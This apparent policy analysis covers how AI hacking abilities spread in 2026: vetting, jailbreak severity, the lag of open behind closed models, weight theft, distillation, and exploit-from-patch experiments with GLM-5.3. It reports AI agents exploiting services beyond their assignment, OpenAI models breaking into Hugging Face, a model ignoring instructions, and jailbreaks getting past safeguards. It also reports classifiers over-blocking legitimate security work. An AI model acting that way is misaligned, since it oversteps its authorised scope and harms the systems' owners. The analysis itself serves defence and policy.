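- Low-risk uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
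- Benign uses include debugging, installing security updates and investigating an attack. Anthropic regards blocking these as a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Suppose, for illustration, that one security request in a thousand is malicious, and that the classifiers catch 99% of those but also flag 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, they would block 99 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Vetting users helps because it adds information that their requests don't contain.

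OpenAI has a separate model for vetted users. GPT-6 Cyber is available to selected customers of Daybreak Red, part of the company's Daybreak security programme. OpenAI still has safeguards to prevent it from helping with attacks that could damage industrial controls or endanger lives. For the other part of the programme, Daybreak Blue, OpenAI announced that from 29 November 2026 it would use the content of sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and safeguards, even if the user had switched off the setting that normally controls this. A researcher working on a client's confidential code might reasonably object to this loss of privacy.

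Vetting people doesn't guarantee that their AI agents will stay within their assigned tasks. In tests without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber exploited services outside its assignment in about 1 in 18 cases (5.51%), compared with about 1 in 1,400 for GPT-6 Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did so. The models that broke into Hugging Face were working for OpenAI itself, so no check on the user would have stopped them.

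Unvetted users may also find a jailbreak, a way past the classifiers. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with help from its partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can discover it. A jailbreak that works for only one flaw may matter little, but a well-known one that works for everything would temporarily give the public the abilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

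A developer can usually fix a jailbreak in a hosted model. But a restriction by user, such as the one Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions, stops working once the weights are published, because people no longer need the developer to give them access.

### How the rules treat a small hacking model

Suppose a company with $40 million in annual revenue trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company then uses another 2 × 10²³ FLOP to teach it to exploit software. The finished model is mediocre at most things but nearly as good at hacking as the best restricted models, and it runs on a gaming computer.

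The model's training compute totals 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American ones. The European Commission could still classify the model by its capabilities, but only if the Commission found out about them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have prohibited the training run, along with any harmless run of the same size.

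Suppose a regulator restricts any model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. This model solves 35% when working alone for two hours per task, but 60% with a debugger and a whole day. The regulator's decision therefore depends on which test the company ran. The company might not have tested the model at all, since California doesn't require a company this small to have a safety framework.

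A company that hosts its model and checks its users can help a student with debugging while giving working exploits only to vetted penetration testers. If it publishes the weights, anyone, including a ransomware gang, can use all of the model's capabilities.

| Rule | If the company hosts the model | If the company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, line at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
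| Compute, limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Training prohibited | Training prohibited |
| Capability, two-hour test without tools | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Capability, day-long test with tools | Restricted | Restricted only if the test comes before publication |
| User | Hacking for vetted users, other uses for everyone | Unrestricted in practice |

For this model, a good test before publication is the only measure in the table that would catch the danger without prohibiting harmless models of the same size. A government could require such a test whenever a developer trains a model to attack software, however little compute the training uses. This rule would cover far fewer models than a requirement to test every small model, but it would miss hacking skills that emerged from ordinary training in programming.

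The choice between an absolute and a relative threshold would still matter. If other companies had already published several equally good models, an absolute threshold would keep this one restricted, which would hinder defenders somewhat and have little effect on attackers. Under a relative threshold like Anthropic's, the company could let everyone use the model to find flaws that the other models also find, even if most hospitals had not yet repaired them.

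## How long the restricted tier stays ahead

Under a relative threshold like Anthropic's, a developer can lift its restrictions once others have an equally capable model. The adaptation buffer ends at about the same time. This timing is one of the few measurable parts of the dispute. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three to ten months. Estimates from 2026 put the gap in hacking at four to seven months.

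### Counting the months

To measure a lag, researchers take an open model, find the earliest closed model that did as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark (a standard test for AI models), gives an example. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months at those scores.

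They point out that the method only measures how long open developers took to reach a level they have already reached. Someone planning defences wants to know when open models will match today's best closed one, and nobody can measure that until it happens. If the latest advance is unusually hard to copy, a forecast based on the past lag will be too short.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open model as caught up if the model beat the older closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months by that standard, and six months when the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

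A third choice is whether to measure the lag only when an open model is released or throughout the period. On the day it is released, an open model might match a closed model that is four months old. If no better open model appears for two months, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's May estimate includes this growth because it averages over every day in the period. For a hospital preparing for attacks, the four-month figure matters more, because attackers can download the model on the day it is released.

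### What the measurements found

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this index, open models lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed completely. In 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The average lag for January to May 2026 was slightly longer, at four months, but this is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because four months falls within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method.

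Two other estimates concern Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found it level with GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), put the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

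*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most detailed study of hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks range in difficulty from the level of a data analyst with little security knowledge to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

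AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

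The range of four to seven months comes from these two kinds of test. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. That suggests the gap narrowed, but two newer models are weak evidence of a trend. A later estimate is no shorter. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

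| Date of estimate | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, 2023–2025 | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter match |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
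| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A study summarised by 4o4-ai put GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, which also fits this range. The study used 291 offensive hacking tasks and ten professionals' estimates of how long a human would take.

### Why the tests disagree

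The WeirdML team compared nine benchmarks whose questions are public with eight whose questions are mostly secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The most likely explanation is that some developers of open models train on the public questions, or adjust their models until the public scores rise.

CAISI found signs of the same thing. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, well below the older Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 80.1.

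Private tests have two problems of their own, both of which would exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Some "private" questions have also passed through the closed developers' own services. The true figure may therefore lie between the public and private results.

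A test can also be too easy to show how far ahead the restricted tier is. On one set of school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

GLM-5.3's results vary even within hacking. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's newer restricted model, Mythos 5. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. In October the security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once,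 the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models.

The restricted tier's lead seems to be shorter for finding software flaws than for carrying out a long attack without human help. A company that maintains software probably has less time to prepare than the closed developers' overall lead, because attackers can use an open model to find a flaw and do the rest themselves.

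### Models nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons leave out models that their developers have not released or shared with testers. Epoch AI warns that its estimate therefore understates the lag, because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. One unreleased model was the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

The time between finishing a model and announcing it helps only the people who know about the model. If a developer finishes a model in January and announces it in April, and an open equivalent appears in August, the developer could use all seven months to repair software, while a water company that first hears of the danger in April has four. Longer secrecy would increase the developer's technical lead but give the water company no extra time unless the developer warned it earlier.

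AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The lag might be shorter than the published figure for a determined attacker with months to build better tools.

### Whether the lead should last

The same money buys more AI ability each year. This performance effect explains why leading developers can stay ahead while their older abilities become cheap, but it doesn't guarantee that their lead will remain large. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets will eventually almost catch up. A 2026 brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises their reasoning.

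They measure a model by its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. Loss falls as training compute grows, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last. A common approximation is

L = E + k / C^α,

where E is a minimum that no amount of training can get below, C is compute adjusted for better algorithms, and k and α are constants. The MIT researchers compare a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on training every year. Better chips and algorithms help both.

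If a dollar buys r times as much effective compute each year, and both developers start with the same budget, the gap between them after t years is

r^(−αt) − (3.6r)^(−αt),

as a share of the loss above the minimum at the start. The brief assumes that chips double in power every two years and that better algorithms double effective compute every eight months. Together these make r about 4. With an illustrative α of 0.15, the gap is 0.14 after one year and reaches its maximum of 0.24 after about three and a half. It then shrinks to 0.11 after ten years and about 0.02 after twenty, even though the leader is by then spending billions of times more. If r were 15, close to the rate that Epoch AI's best guess implies, the gap would start shrinking after two years.

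The calculation is sound given its assumptions, but a small difference in loss can matter a great deal to an attacker. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack 99% of the time and another 97%. If the steps are independent and all of them must work, the first model succeeds in 72% of 32-step attacks and the second in 38%. For 100-step attacks, the figures are 37% and 5%. Two models could therefore seem nearly identical in conversation even if only one was a serious threat to a well-defended network.

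Gundlach and his colleagues acknowledge that their model may not hold in adversarial settings, where a slight advantage can decide the outcome, or when AI systems learn from synthetic data and go beyond imitating people. Hacking is adversarial, and GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, which the loss formula describes less well.

The measurements so far don't show convergence either. According to the WeirdML team, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. In any case, the companies that publish the best open models aren't meek in the MIT sense. Z.ai has raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had revenue of $105 million in 2025. The measured lags compare rich companies with even richer ones, so they could stay at several months for years without proving or disproving the prediction about a developer with $1,000.

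If the prediction is right, restriction becomes less useful over time even if companies keep their secrets perfectly, because the withheld model ends up barely better than the free one. The MIT researchers suggest that large developers use the years before that happens to work out safety procedures for such models. After that, they think, governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as chips.

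### A hard test that fell at the first attempt

The most capable closed models are still improving quickly. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built. Its earlier networks each contained a weak path for models to find, but the new one had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

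OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's summer model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

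The models had advantages that a real attacker might lack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). So the test doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a company. But GPT-5.6 Sol also faced no defenders and still failed, so the newer models are much better.

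Other tests show similar results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on end-to-end attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a harder set of challenges on real software and hardware, Astra's success rate on the easy ones was 63% and Sol's was 14%, but neither model solved any in the hardest category.

Open models were catching up with the summer's leaders during the same months. GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym in August, but by November OpenAI had two models that were far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in time stays constant. A six-month lag amounts to six points if the frontier improves by one point a month, and eighteen if it improves by three.

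If the four-to-seven-month lag also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, an open equivalent would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions against such forecasts, and its July study does not address whether open models will repeat even the jumps of April 2026. Still, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Open developers have recently needed about the same time to match a closed model at hacking.

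### Stolen weights

A lead can also end before anyone trains an equivalent model. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out five security levels according to the kind of thief a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and many insiders.
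- Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 stops those states even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

Developers have mostly said they aim for the middle of this scale or lower. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state programme that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly level 3. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended level 2 for models with dangerous hacking abilities and reserved higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Both statements are old for this field. More recently, Bengio and colleagues doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers, which suggests that developers had not reached level 5 by early 2026.

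One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the files are large. A terabyte takes about two hours to copy at a gigabit per second but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which is long enough that someone may notice the theft. The limit is less useful against an insider who can change it or a thief patient enough to take the weights in small pieces.

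How a theft affects the buffer depends on who steals the model. A state has good reason to keep a stolen model secret, so the public would be no closer to having it, but that state's targets would lose their head start. An employee who believes in open access might publish the weights the same day. RAND's levels describe how hard a model is to steal, but a defender also has to consider what the thief would do with it.

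### Copying through the front door

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. This is the most specific public evidence from a developer, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the evidence doesn't establish how much distillation improved their models.

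The evidence against Z.ai is much weaker. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Similar behaviour in two models can have innocent causes, such as training on the same public text, so this remains an allegation.

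Graphistry's two suspected sources were both publicly available models. A model that only a few dozen vetted organisations can query is harder to distil, because distillation requires a great many answers and the developer can watch each organisation closely. Restricting access may therefore slow the spread of a model's abilities even when its weights are secure. This protection weakens once the developer sells a public version, which is presumably why Anthropic tried to detect distillation in Fable 5.

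### Rivals who get there alone

Another leading developer can quickly catch up with a restricted model without stealing or copying it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI tested both, and gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert hacking puzzles, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

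OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in the two or three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so it must have been working toward similar abilities already. AISI warned that hacking skill was emerging from general improvements in AI. If so, any company that trains a model to program better may also make it better at hacking without intending to. Z.ai's surprise at GLM-5.3 is consistent with this.

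Some claims of rediscovery deserve less confidence because they rest on a company's description of its own product or on a forecast. In June, the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos. At about the same time, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, predicted an open rival to Fable before the end of the year.

### Three clocks

Because of these routes, a restricted ability spreads in stages. First a rival developer has it, then anyone can download it, and finally anyone can run it on ordinary hardware.

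For the abilities of Mythos Preview, the first stage took a few weeks. The length of this stage is what matters for attacks by a state with a strong AI industry, since its agencies may be able to use a domestic company's model, or a stolen one, long before the public can. Outsiders can't measure it reliably, because neither the company nor the state has to announce anything. A government defending its power grid against such a state should probably assume that the buffer is very short or has already ended.

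The second stage took less than five months, if GLM-5.3 counts as equivalent. Anthropic's researchers think it does, at least for building complete attacks on software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 was still weaker than the leading closed models at long attacks. This delay matters most for ransomware gangs and for states without advanced developers. They have money and some skill but can't train such a model themselves.

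Running a downloaded model of this size still takes expensive hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a terabyte of weights would fill the memory of more than 30 top gaming cards. But an attacker can rent the chips or pay a hosting company. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its networks, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the matching Claude models. So price is hardly an obstacle at this stage. The remaining obstacle is that a hosting or cloud company might notice the attack and close the account.

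That obstacle disappears at the third stage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If this also holds for hacking, which the study did not specifically test, then by about April 2027 a home computer could do what Mythos Preview did. This stage matters for individuals who can't afford to rent chips for months or who want to leave no record with a cloud company. It also sets a deadline for governments that hope to catch misuse by making those companies check their customers.

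For simpler crimes, such as most of the campaigns Puri studied, the third clock has already run out. A bank should expect voice-cloning fraud from anyone now, but it may still have some months before a lone amateur can carry out a 32-step attack on its network.

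## Hacking ability in 2026, from restricted model to free download

Advanced hacking is the first dangerous ability to go from a closely restricted model to a free download while people were watching for it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It kept the model off the market and launched Project Glasswing the same day so that selected organisations could use it for defence (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). On 28 August, 143 days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which some evaluators consider about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking software.

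### What Anthropic held back

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something its owner never allowed. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, found a number of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, but produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

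Mythos Preview could often do both. It was a general-purpose model, and according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it also beat Opus 4.6 at most other work. On ExploitBench, it ran code of its own choosing on 21 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic notes that only one other model on the scoreboard had done this at all. That model succeeded on two flaws, with the help of specially built software.

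Anthropic offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million in free use of the model. Members included Mozilla (which makes Firefox), Amazon's cloud business AWS, and the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Fasano and colleagues write that members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

That is the number of flaws discovered, and a discovery protects nobody until a developer repairs the flaw and users install the repair. If developers had repaired 80% of the flaws by late August and 70% of users had installed each repair (both percentages are invented), 44% of the original exposure would have remained when GLM-5.3 came out. Most of it would have been in organisations that install updates late, such as hospitals with old equipment.

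### How big the jump was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately. For exploits, it found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of the trend since early 2025, by about seven months (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on an index combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

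Some people had called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal, and Epoch AI found two innocent explanations. Testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a stronger one. Many of the older tests were also so easy for both models that they could not show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks said Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But Glasswing also brought a lot of money, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic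 used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

The best check on this comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose developers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic mostly withheld skill at building exploits, which attackers need for almost every attack of this kind. Defenders need it too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms. But a defender without access to Mythos Preview could still have found many flaws by spending more on the models already on sale. Some of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have come from the free credits and the sense of urgency, neither of which required restricting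 the model.

### GLM-5.3 becomes a free download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* on the German site KIberblick. A report published the next day on the Chinese site iFeng, also titled *GLM-5.3*, confirms that Z.ai announced the release on the evening of the 28th. Anyone may run the model, modify it and use it commercially. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. The requirement therefore applies to only a few very large companies,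 and criminals would ignore a licence anyway.

The hardware is more of an obstacle. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB, far beyond the memory of an ordinary home computer. In July, a columnist at Lawfare had urged governments to prepare for a world in which everybody has a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a computer on their desk. GLM-5.3 did not bring that about, although rented machines can run it. Z.ai's download page at one point counted about 410,000 downloads in a month, and listed 37 compressed versions that other people had made. (Automated systems download models too, and one person can do so repeatedly, so the number of users is certainly lower.)

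### Whether it reached the level of Mythos Preview

Z.ai published its own test results with the announcement. The table gives the main hacking scores, along with those of the earlier GLM-5.2 and two leading closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reasoning about flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (progress toward an exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
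| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models on CyberGym but was well behind them at building exploits. With six hours per task, it solved about half as many as Anthropic's model, which Baptista and Chen identify as Mythos 5 and Z.ai's own table lists as Fable 5.

However, the relevant model for the 143-day interval is Mythos Preview, which is modestly weaker than Mythos 5. In July, CAISI reported that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, only 2.8 points above the score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's, so the real gap may be nearer six points. Z.ai has a commercial reason to choose flattering tests, but it also published the ones on which its model clearly lost.

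CAISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 and published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne. Four months before GLM-5.3's release was late April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese product, so it might be tempted to exaggerate the danger from China, which would make the gap look smaller, or America's lead, which would make it look larger.

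Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's results. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts, and Mythos in 14%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once in 72% of cases with GLM-5.3 and 78% with Mythos. They are not independent, since a model that fails to exploit a flaw once will often fail again, but the practical difference between the two models looks small.

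Anthropic's researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The same simple techniques failed against the protected Claude models. Anthropic has a stake in this finding because it sells closed models and had predicted that hacking ability would spread. But a company gains little commercially by saying that a free product nearly equals the one it keeps for selected partners.

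Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 lower. Its hacking index puts the model six to seven months behind closed models, level with those of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI doesn't sell a model, so it has less at stake than Z.ai or Anthropic. Its index covers a wider range of hacking tasks than Anthropic's exploit test, which may explain much of the difference.

Tests of long attacks support the lower placing. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attacks, while OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Irregular also found GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to. This is a reason to be careful with all of the model's scores, because some may reflect recall rather than an ability to solve the problem.

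Japan's AI Safety Institute published another evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. The finding agrees with Z.ai's own figures but doesn't show how the model compares with Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into an exploit, but fell short of it at carrying out a long attack alone. So the 143 days are a fair measure of how long exploit building stayed restricted. The delay for the full set of abilities is longer, and Epoch AI's evidence suggests it had not ended when Z.ai published the model.

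### How a published repair can help an attacker

Firefox is open source, so anyone can read its code, including repairs to security flaws. An attacker who compares the code before and after a repair can often work out what the flaw was while users are still running the old version. The time between a repair's publication and its arrival on users' computers is called the patch gap.

Software repairs have long helped attackers find the flaws they fix, but building a working exploit used to take a skilled person a lot of time. In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* showed how far AI had removed that obstacle. Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox repairs and eight of 21 repairs to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish that code. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company switched off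 their safeguards.

In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described how a group at Epoch AI tried the same thing with GLM-5.3. The group imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources and gave the model only information that was public when Mozilla released each version of Firefox. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each one, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

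Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused the work or flagged it. The researchers had called it a security exercise, but their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's.

The $1,000 excludes most of what the researchers spent. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of this, but could spread the expense over many attacks. At these prices, attacking a new version every week for a year would cost roughly $150,000, or about $2,900 a version. That is a significant expense for an individual but probably not for a criminal group.

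The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox depended on a second, previously unpublished flaw, which the model needed to get around the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the version released on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Spending about $100,000 on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

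A working exploit is only part of a crime. An attacker still has to bring victims to the page, avoid detection and use what the page steals. The experiment shows that an attacker with a moderate budget could complete the step that used to require the rarest expertise. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Preparing for an ability before it spreads can also help attackers. Glasswing's members found thousands of flaws, and attackers could study the members' repairs to public code to learn which flaws remained for users who had not yet updated. Few attackers could take advantage of this during the restricted period, but after 28 August anyone who could afford to run GLM-5.3 could try.

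More frequent updates would help a great deal. Suppose a browser ships an update every seven days, and each repair appears in the public code at a random moment during the week before. An attacker who needs 48 hours to turn a repair into an attack could finish before the update for about 71% of repairs, and one who needs 12 hours could do so for about 93%. With daily updates, the slower attacker would always be too late, and the faster one would finish in time for half of the repairs. In practice, the gap between a repair becoming public and reaching users is longer, because repairs may spend more time in a test version and users don't install updates immediately.

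Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers also keep repairs private until they can distribute them, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. Keeping repairs private conflicts with how open-source projects usually work, because their volunteers review one another's work in public. It also offers less protection than it used to, because AI is getting better at reconstructing readable code from finished programs, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

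### The October disclosures

In October, researchers announced serious flaws in so many popular programs that people began calling the month "Black October". The most important were in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP. The worse one let an attacker take over the computer running a website.

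PHP's maintainers planned to release the fixes on 21 October and gave website owners advance notice without explaining the flaws. Dan Lorenc, whose team was helping to test the fixes, says the team had independently found the same problem the previous Friday night, after giving a frontier model little more than an instruction to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Lorenc later decided to ship fixed versions ahead of schedule and apologised for the extra stress this caused the maintainers. News of the fix got out more than six hours early.

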